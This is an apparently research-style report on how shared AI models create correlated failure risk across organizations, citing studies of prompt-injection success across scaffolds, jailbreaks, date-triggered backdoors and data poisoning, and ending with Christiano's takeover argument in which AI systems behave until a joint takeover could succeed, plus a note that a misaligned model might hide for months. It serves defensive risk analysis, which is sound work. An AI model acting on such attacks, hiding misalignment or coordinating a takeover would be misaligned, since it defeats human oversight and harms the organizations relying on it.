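GLM-5.2 is no longer the newest open model. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, according to NIST, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. In UK AISI's tests of hacking ability, K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured the same ability in Kimi K3. An attacker who hijacks an agent running on K3.1 Pro could therefore do far more with an ordinary credential than if the agent ran on an older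 open model.

### Which shared failures become more likely

Models served over an API are more exposed than open-weight models to sudden failures, because a faulty or malicious change reaches every customer through the same channel. The provider can see and repair the problem, so these failures should usually be shorter, as long as someone recognizes them and the provider is trustworthy.

When organizations host open-weight models themselves, a sudden change to all copies is unlikely, but attackers can more easily find a shared weakness and keep exploiting it after it is discovered. Failures would probably be spread over months, as attackers found organizations that had not updated. This would strain emergency responders less than a thousand failures in one week, though there could be more victims in total.

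Unchanged copies of an open-weight model can still fail on the same day if they share a backdoor set to trigger on a certain date. An API provider that learned of such a backdoor beforehand could withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model could only publish a warning, which might not reach the owners in time because the developer could not identify most of them.

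## How much do differences between deployments reduce the correlation?

Differences between deployments can keep most organizations out of a shared failure, as long as the differences are unrelated to one another and still work when the model misbehaves. They are the strongest argument against treating a shared model as a serious common risk. A fault in the model can harm the hospital, the bank and the software firm on the same day only if all three run the affected version, encounter the fault's trigger, and have given their agents the means to do damage without a check that would stop it. Each condition excludes some organizations, and together they may exclude nearly all of them.

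The benchmark *Boiling the Frog* (2026) similarly treats agent safety as a property of a model in a particular scaffold and environment. If that is right, the three organizations have much less in common than you would expect from their shared model.

### What differs between organizations

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between an AI system's deployment context, affordances and permissions. Deployment context is the combination of a use case and an environment. An agent that transcribes an army's old documents and one that helps select its targets share an environment, but only the targeting agent's context is high-stakes. Affordances are the resources and opportunities through which the system can affect the world, such as an email connection. Permissions are the actions it is authorized to take with them. An agent may be able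 to open a social media site without having permission to post there.

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, designed the framework to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. They chose these factors because nobody can yet say which abilities or tendencies in a model would be dangerous. The framework also suits shared failures, because limiting permissions works even against a fault that nobody has identified.

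The table sorts ten differences this way, with one more group for the model and scaffold and another for oversight. It also gives a rough judgment of how each difference affects the three common causes.

| Group | Difference | Shared disposition | Attack on a shared flaw | Compromise at the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and scaffold | Model version | Stops it if the version lacks the tendency | Helps, but attacks often carry over | Stops altered weights, but not data that poisons several versions |
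| Model and scaffold | Instructions | Change how often it appears | Change how often it works | Do little against a backdoor with its own trigger |
| Model and scaffold | Scaffold | Changes how often it appears | Stops some attacks | Avoids tampering with other scaffolds, but not with weights |
| Context | Data the agent reads | May never bring it out | May give the attacker no way in | May never contain the trigger |
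| Affordances | Tools | Limit the kinds of harm | Limit the kinds of harm | Limit the kinds of harm |
| Affordances | Network separation | Limits how far harm spreads | Can keep stolen data from leaving | Can cut off contact with the attacker |
| Permissions | Permissions | Limit the harm | Limit the harm | Limit the harm, even from stolen tokens |
| Permissions | Human approval | Stops actions that look wrong | Stops actions that look wrong | Does the same, but not against stolen tokens |
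| Permissions | Credential lifetime | Does little | Limits later use of stolen credentials | Limits later use of stolen credentials |
| Oversight | Logging | Helps only after the fact | Helps only after the fact | Helps only after the fact |

### Changing only the instructions

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested how much a model's instructions affect its actions. The researchers gave six models simulated tools in six fields of work and asked them to do forbidden things, such as retrieving patients' records. Most requests used a jailbreak, which is wording meant to bypass a model's safety training. The researchers varied only the end of the system prompt. A cautious ending told the model to check that each action was authorized, while an eager one told it to call tools proactively.

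GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden action in 27% of runs with the cautious ending and 84% with the eager one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 5% and 26%. The wording clearly matters, but varying it falls far short of making the deployments independent. If 10,000 organizations ran GPT-5.2, half with each ending, and all received such requests, about 5,550 agents would attempt a forbidden action.

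The kind of work also made a large difference. With a neutral prompt, Sonnet 4.5 attempted forbidden actions in 2% of runs in human resources and 51% in computer infrastructure. The bank's patching agent does infrastructure work, so it may be much more likely to attempt forbidden actions than an agent that answers questions about staff holidays.

A sentence that looks harmless can have an even larger effect. In *History Anchors* (2026), models read a record of three harmful steps and chose the next action from four options. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe action in 100 scenarios. With one added sentence asking for behavior consistent with the earlier steps, the same models chose unsafe actions 91% to 98% of the time.

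Instructions can also hide or reveal a trait trained into a model. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained to take on a Hitler persona. They identified as Hitler 31% of the time without a system prompt, 69% of the time when told to be funny while roleplaying, and never when told to adopt an unexpected character. Such a model could seem normal at one organization and not at another. But the models' rate of misaligned answers to other questions varied much less, from 3% to 19%. These were also answers in conversation rather than actions.

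These results show that organizations can get very different behavior from the same weights if they give different instructions. They also show that shared instructions can cause a shared fault that the weights alone would not produce. If a popular template included the sentence from *History Anchors*, every organization that copied the template could have the fault, even if they used models from different companies.

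### Changing only the scaffold

Attempts to hijack the same model can succeed over four times as often in one scaffold as in another. In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) hid hostile instructions in the material for 128 simulated tasks and ran each task three times. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against four models in three scaffolds.

| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | Nanobot |
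|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 14.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.0% | 65.4% | 37.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 65.6% | 55.2% |

In one case, GLM-5.2 gave away newly issued credentials in the OpenClaw scaffold but rejected the corresponding request in Nanobot. Bai and colleagues suggest that the two scaffolds differ in how they present the source of a text and what the agent is authorized to do. No scaffold was safest for every model, so an organization can't protect itself just by choosing the scaffold with the best reputation.

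Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ActBench*, found a smaller effect. They ran DeepSeek V4 Pro in six scaffolds, and the attack success rate ranged from 73.7% to 94.4% depending on the scaffold. When they kept the OpenClaw scaffold and changed the model, the rate ranged from 10.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 94.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. They conclude that the model matters more than the scaffold.

That conclusion may be too strong, because DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most vulnerable of the 15 models in OpenClaw, and the failure rate of a model that nearly always fails can't vary much from one scaffold to another. *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, found that the choice of scaffold affects safety more in stronger models than in weaker ones. Large organizations are more likely to give privileged work to strong models, so scaffold differences could matter more for these organizations than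 Yao and colleagues' figures suggest.

The effect also depends on the attack. In *ActBench*, the average score for attacks that planted false information in an agent's memory ranged from 0.24 to 0.98 across the six scaffolds, where 1 means complete success. Scaffolds control what an agent remembers, so one would expect them to differ on these attacks. Attacks that tricked the agent into misusing a tool scored at least 0.91 in all six scaffolds.

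An attacker can sometimes remove differences in vulnerability between deployments by choosing another method. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) tested seven scaffolds running the same model. In one existing kind of attack, a tool's updated instructions called for an additional operation. Claude Code carried out such operations in 297 of 300 tasks, while OpenCode did so in none. But the paper's own attack, which takes effect while the agent uses a tool normally, succeeded every time in all seven scaffolds. Testing only the older attack would have missed OpenCode's vulnerability.

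Different scaffolds can also all make the same model less safe. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) used an automated method that keeps rewording a harmful request until the model complies. The method succeeded on 2% of requests to GPT-5.5 without a scaffold, but on 38% to 60% across different scaffolds for scientific work. Other combinations of model and scaffold were as safe as the model alone, or safer.

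The largest study, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), found that scaffolds had almost no effect on average. It scored 60,112 answers that six models gave, with and without scaffolds, to questions about topics such as bias and truthfulness. The type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in the results. Two of the three scaffolds changed average safety scores by less than a percentage point, and the third lowered them by 7.3 points.

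But the average included large changes in opposite directions. The scaffold with the larger effect splits a question into smaller tasks and combines the answers. On questions that test for flattery, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Part of this may be an artifact of the test, since the scaffold usually left the multiple-choice options out of the smaller tasks. Gringras also measured answers rather than actions, so the study is weaker evidence about privileged agents than the hijacking tests.

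As with the prompt-injection competitions, average success rates don't show how many organizations one attack would harm. Researchers would also need to publish which attacks succeeded in each scaffold.

### Barriers outside the model

Barriers that don't depend on the model's judgment are more reliable than differences in wording. Cartagena and Teixeira also tested software that checked each tool call and blocked forbidden ones. The models' shared tendency remained, and they attempted forbidden actions about as often as before. But the share of runs that exposed personal data fell, by amounts ranging from 6 percentage points for Sonnet 4.5 to 31 for GLM-4.7. When the software only recorded the calls, the models' behavior did not measurably change, so logging alone doesn't interrupt any of the common causes.

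Combining several defenses can greatly reduce the number of successful attacks. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that filtering suspicious content cut the average success rate from 73.2% to 41.0%. Clearer boundaries between instructions and data brought it down to 23.4%, and the complete set of defenses to 8.7%. Most of the attacks that still worked were sophisticated. A skilled attacker would use those, so the defenses may help less against a serious campaign than the average suggests.

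Organizations that run the same model version don't all have the same safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol caused bad outcomes in 22.0% of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehavior, and in 4.3% with Auto-review, a safeguard that can refuse an agent's actions. OpenAI normally provides Auto-review in its own products, Codex and ChatGPT Work, but a firm that builds its own agent on the API would probably have to add something similar. The GPT-6 Astra model caused bad outcomes in 2.4% of the tasks without Auto-review, fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol did with it, so an organization's model version can matter more than its added safeguards.

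A safeguard that many organizations share can become a common cause of failure. If an update made Auto-review approve everything, all the organizations relying on it would lose that safeguard at the same time.

Permissions are probably the most dependable barrier, because a model can't exceed a limit that the payment system enforces. The hospital's invoice limit would hold under any instructions and against any of the three common causes. Network separation is similarly strong if the agent has no route around it. Human approval works when the person has enough time and information to judge the action, but a person who approves hundreds of routine patches a day may stop very little.

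These barriers work only if the agent can't change them. Bai and colleagues found that, in all three scaffolds, attacks succeeded most often when the agent was setting up connections, credentials or security policies. An agent with that job could weaken the limits meant to contain it. The bank should therefore not let its patching agent edit its own permissions, even though the agent already administers laptops.

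Differences in wording, the agent's job title or the brand of scaffold are superficial by comparison. They may prevent a particular failure, but nobody can know in advance which one. A different model version is a more substantial difference, but it helps only if that version lacks the fault.

### How filters reduce the number of failures

An illustrative example shows how much separate filters can achieve together. Suppose a fault affects one model version, and of 10,000 firms:

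- 40% run the affected version, which leaves 4,000.
- 30% of those give the agent write access to production systems, which leaves 1,200.
- 50% of those require no human approval, which leaves 600.
- 20% of those meet the trigger, which leaves 120.

These percentages are invented. The fault harms 1.2% of the firms, whereas a shock in the partial-shock world harms 10%. If such shocks are rare and can hit any firm, the pairwise correlation r roughly equals the share of firms that each shock hits. The filters therefore reduce r from about 0.1 to 0.012 and raise the effective number of independent deployments from about 10 to 83.

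That is a large reduction, but 120 simultaneous failures would still be serious. The SolarWinds attackers are thought to have exploited about that many organizations.

### When firms copy the same defaults

Each percentage in the calculation is a share of the firms that remain after the previous step. A researcher is more likely to know the percentages for the whole market. Multiplying those gives the right answer only if the characteristics are unrelated, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

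Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 firms install the same popular product. By default, it uses the affected version, has write access, asks for no approval and reads the kind of text that triggers the fault. All 1,000 fail. To keep the market-wide percentages at 40%, 30%, 50% and 20%, the other 9,000 firms must include 3,000 with the affected version, 2,000 with write access, 4,000 without approval and 1,000 that meet the trigger. If these characteristics are unrelated among the 9,000, the number of them that fail is

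9,000 × (3/9) × (2/9) × (4/9) × (1/9) ≈ 33

One popular product is enough to bring back the partial-shock scenario. It raises the total to about 1,033, almost nine times the original answer, even though the market-wide percentages are unchanged.

Links between the characteristics can also reduce the number of failures. Firms that give agents write access may be more careful than others and usually require approval. If only 10% of these firms don't require it, the number of failures falls to 24.

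| How the characteristics are related | Firms that fail |
|---|---|
| Firms with write access usually require approval | 24 |
| Unrelated | 120 |
| 1,000 firms share one product's defaults | About 1,033 |
| Every firm that meets the trigger also has the other three | 2,000 |

With these market-wide percentages, the total could be zero, and it can't exceed 2,000 because only 20% of firms meet the trigger. A survey that reports only separate percentages for model choice, permissions and approval would therefore reveal very little about the size of a shared failure.

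Many coding agents read a text file of standing instructions at the start of each session. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports that more than 40,000 open-source projects use one such format, AGENTS.md. According to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), the agent can write the first version of this file by following a prompt built into the product. Thousands of organizations could therefore have instructions with a common origin but think of them as their own.

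This evidence is limited because the files share a format but not necessarily their contents, which commonly describe a project's own structure, rules and tests. The files also rarely determine what an agent can do. Default permissions and approval settings matter more, but no available study measures how often organizations leave them unchanged or how strongly they are correlated.

Competition could make organizations more alike over time. Stix and colleagues expect economic pressure to lead even organizations that are careful at first to give AI systems broader affordances and permissions. In the original example, suppose the share of organizations with write access rises from 30% to 60%, and the share of those that don't require approval rises from 50% to 80%. The number of failures then rises from 120 to 384, even though the model and the attack are the same.

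### The most connected organizations

Counting failed deployments can understate the harm, because some organizations have access to many others. An identity provider runs other companies' login systems, and a managed service firm administers its clients' computers. If an agent at either kind of company fails, differences among the clients' AI agents may not protect them, since the failure reaches them through a supplier they already trust. The Kaseya ransomware reached most of its victims through the firms that managed their computers.

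Suppose 100 of the 10,000 firms are managed service firms, each with access to 100 clients. If they pass through the filters at the average rate, about one of them fails, which exposes roughly 120 clients. But changing other companies' systems is their business, and they save money by automating it. If all of them give their agents write access and 80% require no approval for routine changes, the number that fail is

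100 × 0.4 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 6.4

and about 640 clients are exposed. These figures are also invented, but they show how a filter can exclude most firms and still miss the ones that matter most.

Highly connected firms may instead be more careful than average, since they could lose all their clients after a failure. Regulators also watch them more closely. Stix and colleagues note that the European Union's NIS-2 cybersecurity rules list digital infrastructure and IT service management among the sectors of "high criticality". A service firm can limit the damage by using a separate agent and credential for each client, so that no single agent can reach them all. If one fault affected all those agents, separate credentials would help little, but a human check before changes reach more than a few clients could still contain the fault.

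## Does using models from several companies remove the shared risk?

Using models from several companies makes it much less likely that every organization fails at once, but models from different companies are less independent than they seem. Giving several models access can also increase an organization's own risk.

Computer security specialists had a similar debate in 2003, when Dan Geer and six others published *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*. Nearly all personal computers ran Windows, so a worm that exploited one flaw could spread around the world, as the Blaster worm had a month earlier. The paper argued that Microsoft made this worse by tying its products closely together, which made them complex and hard for customers to replace. It recommended that governments require critical industries to use more than one operating system.

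Critics questioned the paper's motives, because the trade association that published it represented competitors of Microsoft. They also objected that a company with three operating systems has to patch, configure and monitor all three, and its staff may know none of them well. Many attacks trick a person or exploit an application that runs on every system, so a different operating system doesn't stop them.

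*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider, 2009) argued that the usual case against monoculture was too simple. A single system is easier to configure securely, and automatic techniques can make copies of one program differ. For example, an operating system can load a program at a different memory address on each computer, so an attack that relies on a fixed address fails on most of them.

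### What three vendors change

Suppose three AI vendors each have a 1% chance a year of a serious compromise, and these events are independent. The chance that at least one vendor is compromised is

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%

and the chance that all three are is

0.01³ = 0.000001, or one in a million

Which figure matters to the bank depends on how it uses the vendors. If agents from all three can change its laptops, an attacker can harm the bank by compromising any one vendor, but if agents from two vendors have to approve each change, the attacker needs to compromise both.

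The last column of the table assumes that 10% of each vendor's risk comes from a cause that affects all three, as in the beta-factor model.

| How the bank uses the vendors | Chance of harm if vendors are independent | Chance of harm if 10% of the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor | 1% | 1% |
| Three vendors, each able to act alone | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Three vendors, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.12% |
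| Three vendors, all must agree | 0.0001% | 0.10% |

Even this small shared cause makes a compromise of all three vendors a thousand times as likely. Requiring three approvals is then barely safer than requiring two.

For a whole market, the result depends on whether organizations spread across the vendors. If 10,000 organizations each choose one of three vendors and split evenly, the expected number exposed is still 100 a year, but compromising one vendor exposes about 3,333 of them instead of 10,000. When victims share responders, disruption grows with the square of the number of simultaneous failures, so three events of that size cause about a third as much disruption in total as one event that hits all 10,000.

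If all 10,000 organizations give privileged access to all three vendors, a compromise of any one vendor can reach every organization, and such compromises happen about three times as often as with a single vendor. Real companies are probably somewhere in between, because many use or test several model families but may give privileged access to only one.

### How often models make the same mistake

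Models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards. The Hugging Face data covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the Stanford HELM data covered 71 models and 14,042 questions.

When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. But random picking is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two people who had never met would agree more often than chance.

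Sharing a developer raised agreement by only 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2.2 points on Helm. Accuracy mattered more than sharing a developer on Helm. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree about 13.5 points more often than two average models. An organization that chooses the best model from each of three companies may therefore get less independence than one that includes a weaker model.

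Brand names can reveal little about whether two models make similar errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

They also had 20 models, from five companies, rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. In a simulated market, 20 firms hiring for the same job each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants randomly and independently, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, so not all of this agreement was necessarily error.

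### Why two studies disagree about developers

A later study, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), found no clear effect of sharing a developer. The researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied in features such as price trends and analysts' opinions. They estimated how strongly each model traded on the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared the models on the behavior that this gap did not explain.

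These parts were correlated, and more strongly among more capable models. Having the same developer did not significantly predict the correlation between two models (p = 0.39 or 0.28, depending on the measure of capability).

The studies conflict less than they seem to. Seven models make only 21 pairs, while the 71 models on Helm make 2,485. Uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs, so an effect as small as the one on Helm would be almost impossible to detect with 21. Kim and colleagues themselves found no significant effect of developer among the 190 pairs in their résumé test. The studies also measured different things, since an unexplained trade isn't necessarily a mistake. They agree that more capable models behave more alike.

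Ross and colleagues also estimated how much mixing models could help. The variance of unexplained behavior was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over more models could not reduce it below about 0.010. By the formula for the effective number of independent deployments, any number of these models would count as at most about two independent ones.

In one set of market simulations, shared comments misled models from different companies. Each simulated market used one of three models, two from Anthropic and one from Google. When the commentary was mixed, every trade by every model pushed the price toward the asset's true value. The researchers then gave all the traders comments claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and telling them to trade on a lower one. The share of trades in the right direction fell to between 42% and 68%. When AI agents made up the whole market,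 pricing errors reached five to seven times their usual level. Because the comments included instructions, the test resembles prompt injection as well as ordinary misinformation.

### Where the similarity comes from

Overlapping training data is a plausible reason for shared mistakes. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, analyze what happens when several models learn from one dataset. Suppose a rare kind of case makes up a share p of all cases, and the dataset contains n examples. The chance that it contains no example of the rare case is

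(1 − p)ⁿ

If a case occurs once in a million examples, a dataset of a million examples has about a 37% chance of not including it. Every model trained on that dataset would then have no example of the case to learn from, and all of them could fail on it. With three separate datasets of the same size, the chance that all three lack an example is only 0.37³, or about 5%.

The proof concerns simple classifiers, and AI companies' datasets overlap without being identical. Still, the proof explains why training another model on the same data may not remove a blind spot. Ross and colleagues suggest that blind spots may also persist because companies train their models toward similar human preferences.

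### Choosing models that differ

Buyers may be able to measure how different two models are instead of relying on their makers' names. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested a method that uses file compression. If two texts have a similar structure, a program can compress them better together than separately. For responses x and y, the basic distance is

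[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

where C is the compressed length and xy is the two responses joined together. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of this distance that they could predict from the same responses with their characters scrambled, so that length and common characters would not drive the result.

They measured these distances between 38 models from 20 providers, using answers to 100 open-ended prompts, and then gave the models ten unrelated tests. Pairs that were further apart shared fewer wrong answers on every test, after adjusting for capability and for how similar the responses were in meaning. The average correlation was a modest −0.216, and it shrank to about half that when the researchers used a stronger method to measure meaning.

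The practical benefit was also modest. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, groups chosen for their differences gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou think the gain was small partly because today's models don't differ much.

An organization might instead use one company's model to check another's work. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested teams in which one agent wrote code and four others reviewed it over five rounds. Overall, review reduced security vulnerabilities by up to 50%. But some kinds of vulnerability became more common in the code that reviewers considered ready to use, including a flaw that lets an attacker redirect a website's visitors to another address.

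Several of these blind spots appeared in models from different developers, and they persisted when the researchers used different models for writing and reviewing. Rerunning a team with different random choices didn't remove them either, so randomness in a model's answers is a poor substitute for the automatic diversity that Birman and Schneider recommended. Two software firms with different AI vendors could therefore release products with the same flaw.

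Ganesh and colleagues used Qwen, DeepSeek, Nemotron and Kimi models, so their result may not apply to a team that combines Claude, GPT and Gemini. A reviewer model from another company may still help by making a blind spot less common, but the blind spot can persist. The finding is a good reason not to count that reviewer as an independent safeguard.

### From wrong answers to harmful actions

Most of these studies measure mistakes on test questions, which are weak evidence of how agents use their access. Two models might choose the same wrong answer on a chemistry test but respond differently to an order to delete a company's records. An agent can also know the right answer and still take a harmful action.

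The experiments on agents' behavior suggest that using a second vendor's models considerably reduces the risk from some shared dispositions. In the experiment where Claude models often mislabeled transcripts of ethical refusals, models from four other companies rarely did. A check by one of those models would probably have caught many of the errors.

A second vendor helps less against a skilled attacker, because many of the prompt injections that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on other models. If attacks that got past the bank's first approving agent had a 60% chance of getting past the second, the second agent would stop only 40% of them, whereas it would stop 99% if it had a 1% failure rate and its failures were independent of the first agent's.

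If someone altered the weights of one company's model, another company's model would be unaffected unless one had been trained on the other's output or both had been trained on the same poisoned data. Using several vendors probably helps most in this case. It doesn't help if a thief steals credentials from a service that all the vendors use.

### Does the defense of monoculture apply to access?

Hedden and Raghavan defend monoculture mainly in hiring, but part of their defense applies to AI agents. They object that models of its harms usually compare it with fully independent decision-makers, who are unlikely to exist because human recruiters share biases and algorithms share training data. The studies of language models support this objection, since using three vendors instead of one doesn't provide three independent chances of avoiding a mistake.

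They also point out that a single system can combine many algorithms. In their simulations, a shared ranking that averaged the firms' separate estimates found better candidates than separate rankings or an ordinary shared ranking. A security product could likewise ask several vendors' models to judge an action before allowing it. But if thousands of organizations bought that product, a fault in the software that combines the judgments would be a new risk they all shared.

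Hedden and Raghavan's argument depends on a fixed number of jobs, so it doesn't apply to computer break-ins. An attacker who enters a hospital's network can still enter a bank's. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that film awards also differ from jobs, because every jury can give its prize to the same actor.

They also discuss whether a monoculture gives people one big target for "gaming", meaning improving a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. They reply that when firms use different algorithms, candidates can still game one firm's. When organizations use different AI vendors, an attacker can likewise concentrate on one vendor, but a successful attack reaches fewer organizations if it doesn't work on the other vendors' models.

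Perhaps the most compelling objection to a monoculture, according to Hedden and Raghavan, is that it explores too little. If everyone follows the same evidence, an option that starts badly may never get another chance. They prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely to identify the better of two options. The argument carries over well to AI vendors. If nearly every hospital used one company's agents, nobody would learn much about whether another company's agents were safer in hospitals.

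### The outages of September 3, 2026

Different AI companies can also depend on the same data centers, networks and other suppliers. On the morning of September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but it was unusual for all three services to fail at once.

CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* says Claude's errors began at about 6:23 a.m. Pacific time and Grok's at 6:30. OpenAI's trouble began at around 7:43, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Some users also reported problems with Google's Gemini, but Google had not acknowledged any.

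The companies gave different explanations. OpenAI blamed a routing error, and Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue without naming an outside supplier. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* reports that SpaceXAI, Grok's developer, blamed an outage at its Memphis data center and apologized to "compute partners" it did not name.

Anthropic may have been one of them. It had signed an agreement to use all the computing capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis. Claude's errors also began within minutes of Grok's. A shared cause is therefore plausible, but neither company had confirmed one in the first days after the outage.

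The link to ChatGPT is much weaker. ChatGPT's problems started more than an hour later, and the public status pages of Microsoft, Amazon and Cloudflare showed no major failure at the time. ITPro reports speculation that people who could not use Grok or Claude had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI's explanation doesn't support this, but the risk is real for organizations that rely on a backup vendor. If one vendor fails and thousands of organizations switch to the same backup at once, they can overload it.

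The timing could also have been a coincidence. If each service had a noticeable outage on one day in ten, all three would have one on the same day about once in 1,000 days by chance, or roughly every three years. Outages within a few hours of each other would be rarer.

OpenAI (2026) traced an earlier outage, on July 23, to failed network maintenance at an outside infrastructure provider. The provider's automatic defenses against traffic attacks then caused a second wave of disruption, and the problems lasted almost seven hours. An organization whose backup vendor relied on the same part of that provider's network might have lost access to both vendors.

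These outages stopped agents from working and are not known to have caused harmful actions. They are still useful evidence about how independent AI companies are from one another, because an attacker who controlled a shared supplier might also be able to affect several of them.

### Other parts that vendors share

AI companies can also share outside testers. One testing partner's configuration error contributed to all four security incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. A tester that uses the same setup for several developers exposes all their models to its mistakes, even if the models have different weights.

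Agents on different companies' models also read the same documents, and several kinds installed the researchers' test packages listed in llms.txt files. Using two vendors would have given a bank little protection if both agents had followed the same instructions.

Using several vendors can add a shared component. A company that uses Claude, GPT and Gemini has more reason to install a gateway library such as LiteLLM than one that uses only Claude and can connect to Anthropic directly. A theft like the one through LiteLLM in March 2026 could then expose the company's keys for all three vendors.

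## Would access in many organizations turn into coordinated action?

Agents with access in many organizations would act together only if they had a common aim and some way to fit their actions together. Agents in security tests have coordinated after finding a place to leave one another messages. There is no known case of this among agents that work for unrelated organizations.

### What agents with limited credentials could do

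Many copies of a model can make the same error without pursuing a shared goal. Suppose a flaw leads the purchasing agents of 1,000 hospitals to approve one false invoice each, and every hospital caps invoices at $5,000. The hospitals lose up to $5 million in total, but none loses more than $5,000, and no agent's mistake gives another agent more power. A shared error can do more damage if outsiders can exploit it, for example if agents at 1,000 banks switch off the same security tool and criminals notice.

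Copies with a common aim could also make matching choices without exchanging messages. Two people who want to meet in Paris but can't contact each other may both go to the Eiffel Tower, because each expects the other to think of it. Copies that chose the same moment this way could act at thousands of organizations before any defender was warned. But they would struggle with a plan in which one step depends on another, because no copy would know whether the earlier step had worked.

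Agents that communicate could combine permissions that are fairly harmless separately. For example, neither the software firm's agent nor the bank's agent could get tampered code onto every laptop alone. But if the first merged the code and the second installed it, the code would reach every laptop unless a test or a human check stopped it.

A plan that depends on agents in particular organizations is fragile. If it needs five, and each independently has a 60% chance of doing its part, all five do so only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). A plan that can use any five of 10,000 agents is much more likely to have enough participants, but the agents must then exchange messages to learn who has joined and what access each one has.

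A human can also coordinate the agents. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, William Anderson's August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group known as GTG-1002 had Claude split the work into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents then carried out. Those agents did not have to share the group's aim. Someone who hijacked agents at many organizations could direct them in a similar way, without the large staff that the SolarWinds attackers would have needed to use all their footholds.

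### Christiano's two stable outcomes

AI systems might behave well while they expect misbehavior to fail, then all misbehave once they could succeed together. Christiano (2023) made this argument in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* about a future in which AI systems write most code, run factories and data centers, and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. A single system that misbehaved would fail because the others would oppose it or alert humans, but if most of the others were also trying to take control, nobody would be left to stop it.

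A simple calculation shows why both situations can be stable. Suppose a system gains B if a joint attempt succeeds, loses C if it joins and the attempt fails, and gets nothing if it behaves. If the chance of success is s, joining pays when

sB − (1 − s)C > 0, which means s > C / (B + C)

When C is nine times B, the system gains from joining only if s, the chance of success, is above 90%. If all the others behave, s is close to zero and the system does best to behave too, but if nearly all of them join, s may exceed 90%, which would make joining the better choice. Christiano compares this to a revolt or a coup, which people join when they think enough others will.

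Several things could lead the systems to act together. A war could make it harder for humans to notice and correct problems. A few failures could make a loss of control look more likely, which would lead more systems to join. The systems could also tell one another when to act. The easier a joint takeover would be, the fewer defections it would take to start one.

Training against small failures may not prevent large ones. If developers penalize a system for taking over one server, it may learn to behave, or to wait until it can make an attempt too big for humans to correct. Christiano didn't know which was more likely. He put the chance of such outcomes at "tens of percent" and expected clear experimental evidence in advance if the problem was real.

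In its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could in principle do nothing noticeable for months to avoid getting caught. Anthropic considers this very unlikely in models up to Opus 4.6, because they would probably have made revealing mistakes first. It is less sure that its experience with older models applies to Mythos Preview, which is much more capable.

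The hospital, the bank and the software firm differ greatly from Christiano's scenario, because their agents hold only a few limited credentials and humans still run most of the systems around them. The argument also requires agents with goals that a takeover would advance. In the incidents that companies have disclosed, agents mostly broke rules to finish a task, and a takeover would do little to help an agent whose only goal is to finish its task.

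People at a protest differ in courage and judgment, so they join gradually. Copies of a single model that see the same evidence would probably reach the same conclusion at about the same time, which makes one part of the argument stronger for them than for a human crowd. But they would first have to see the same evidence, and an agent that reads only invoices has little idea what agents elsewhere are about to do.

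### Can copies make the same choice without messages?

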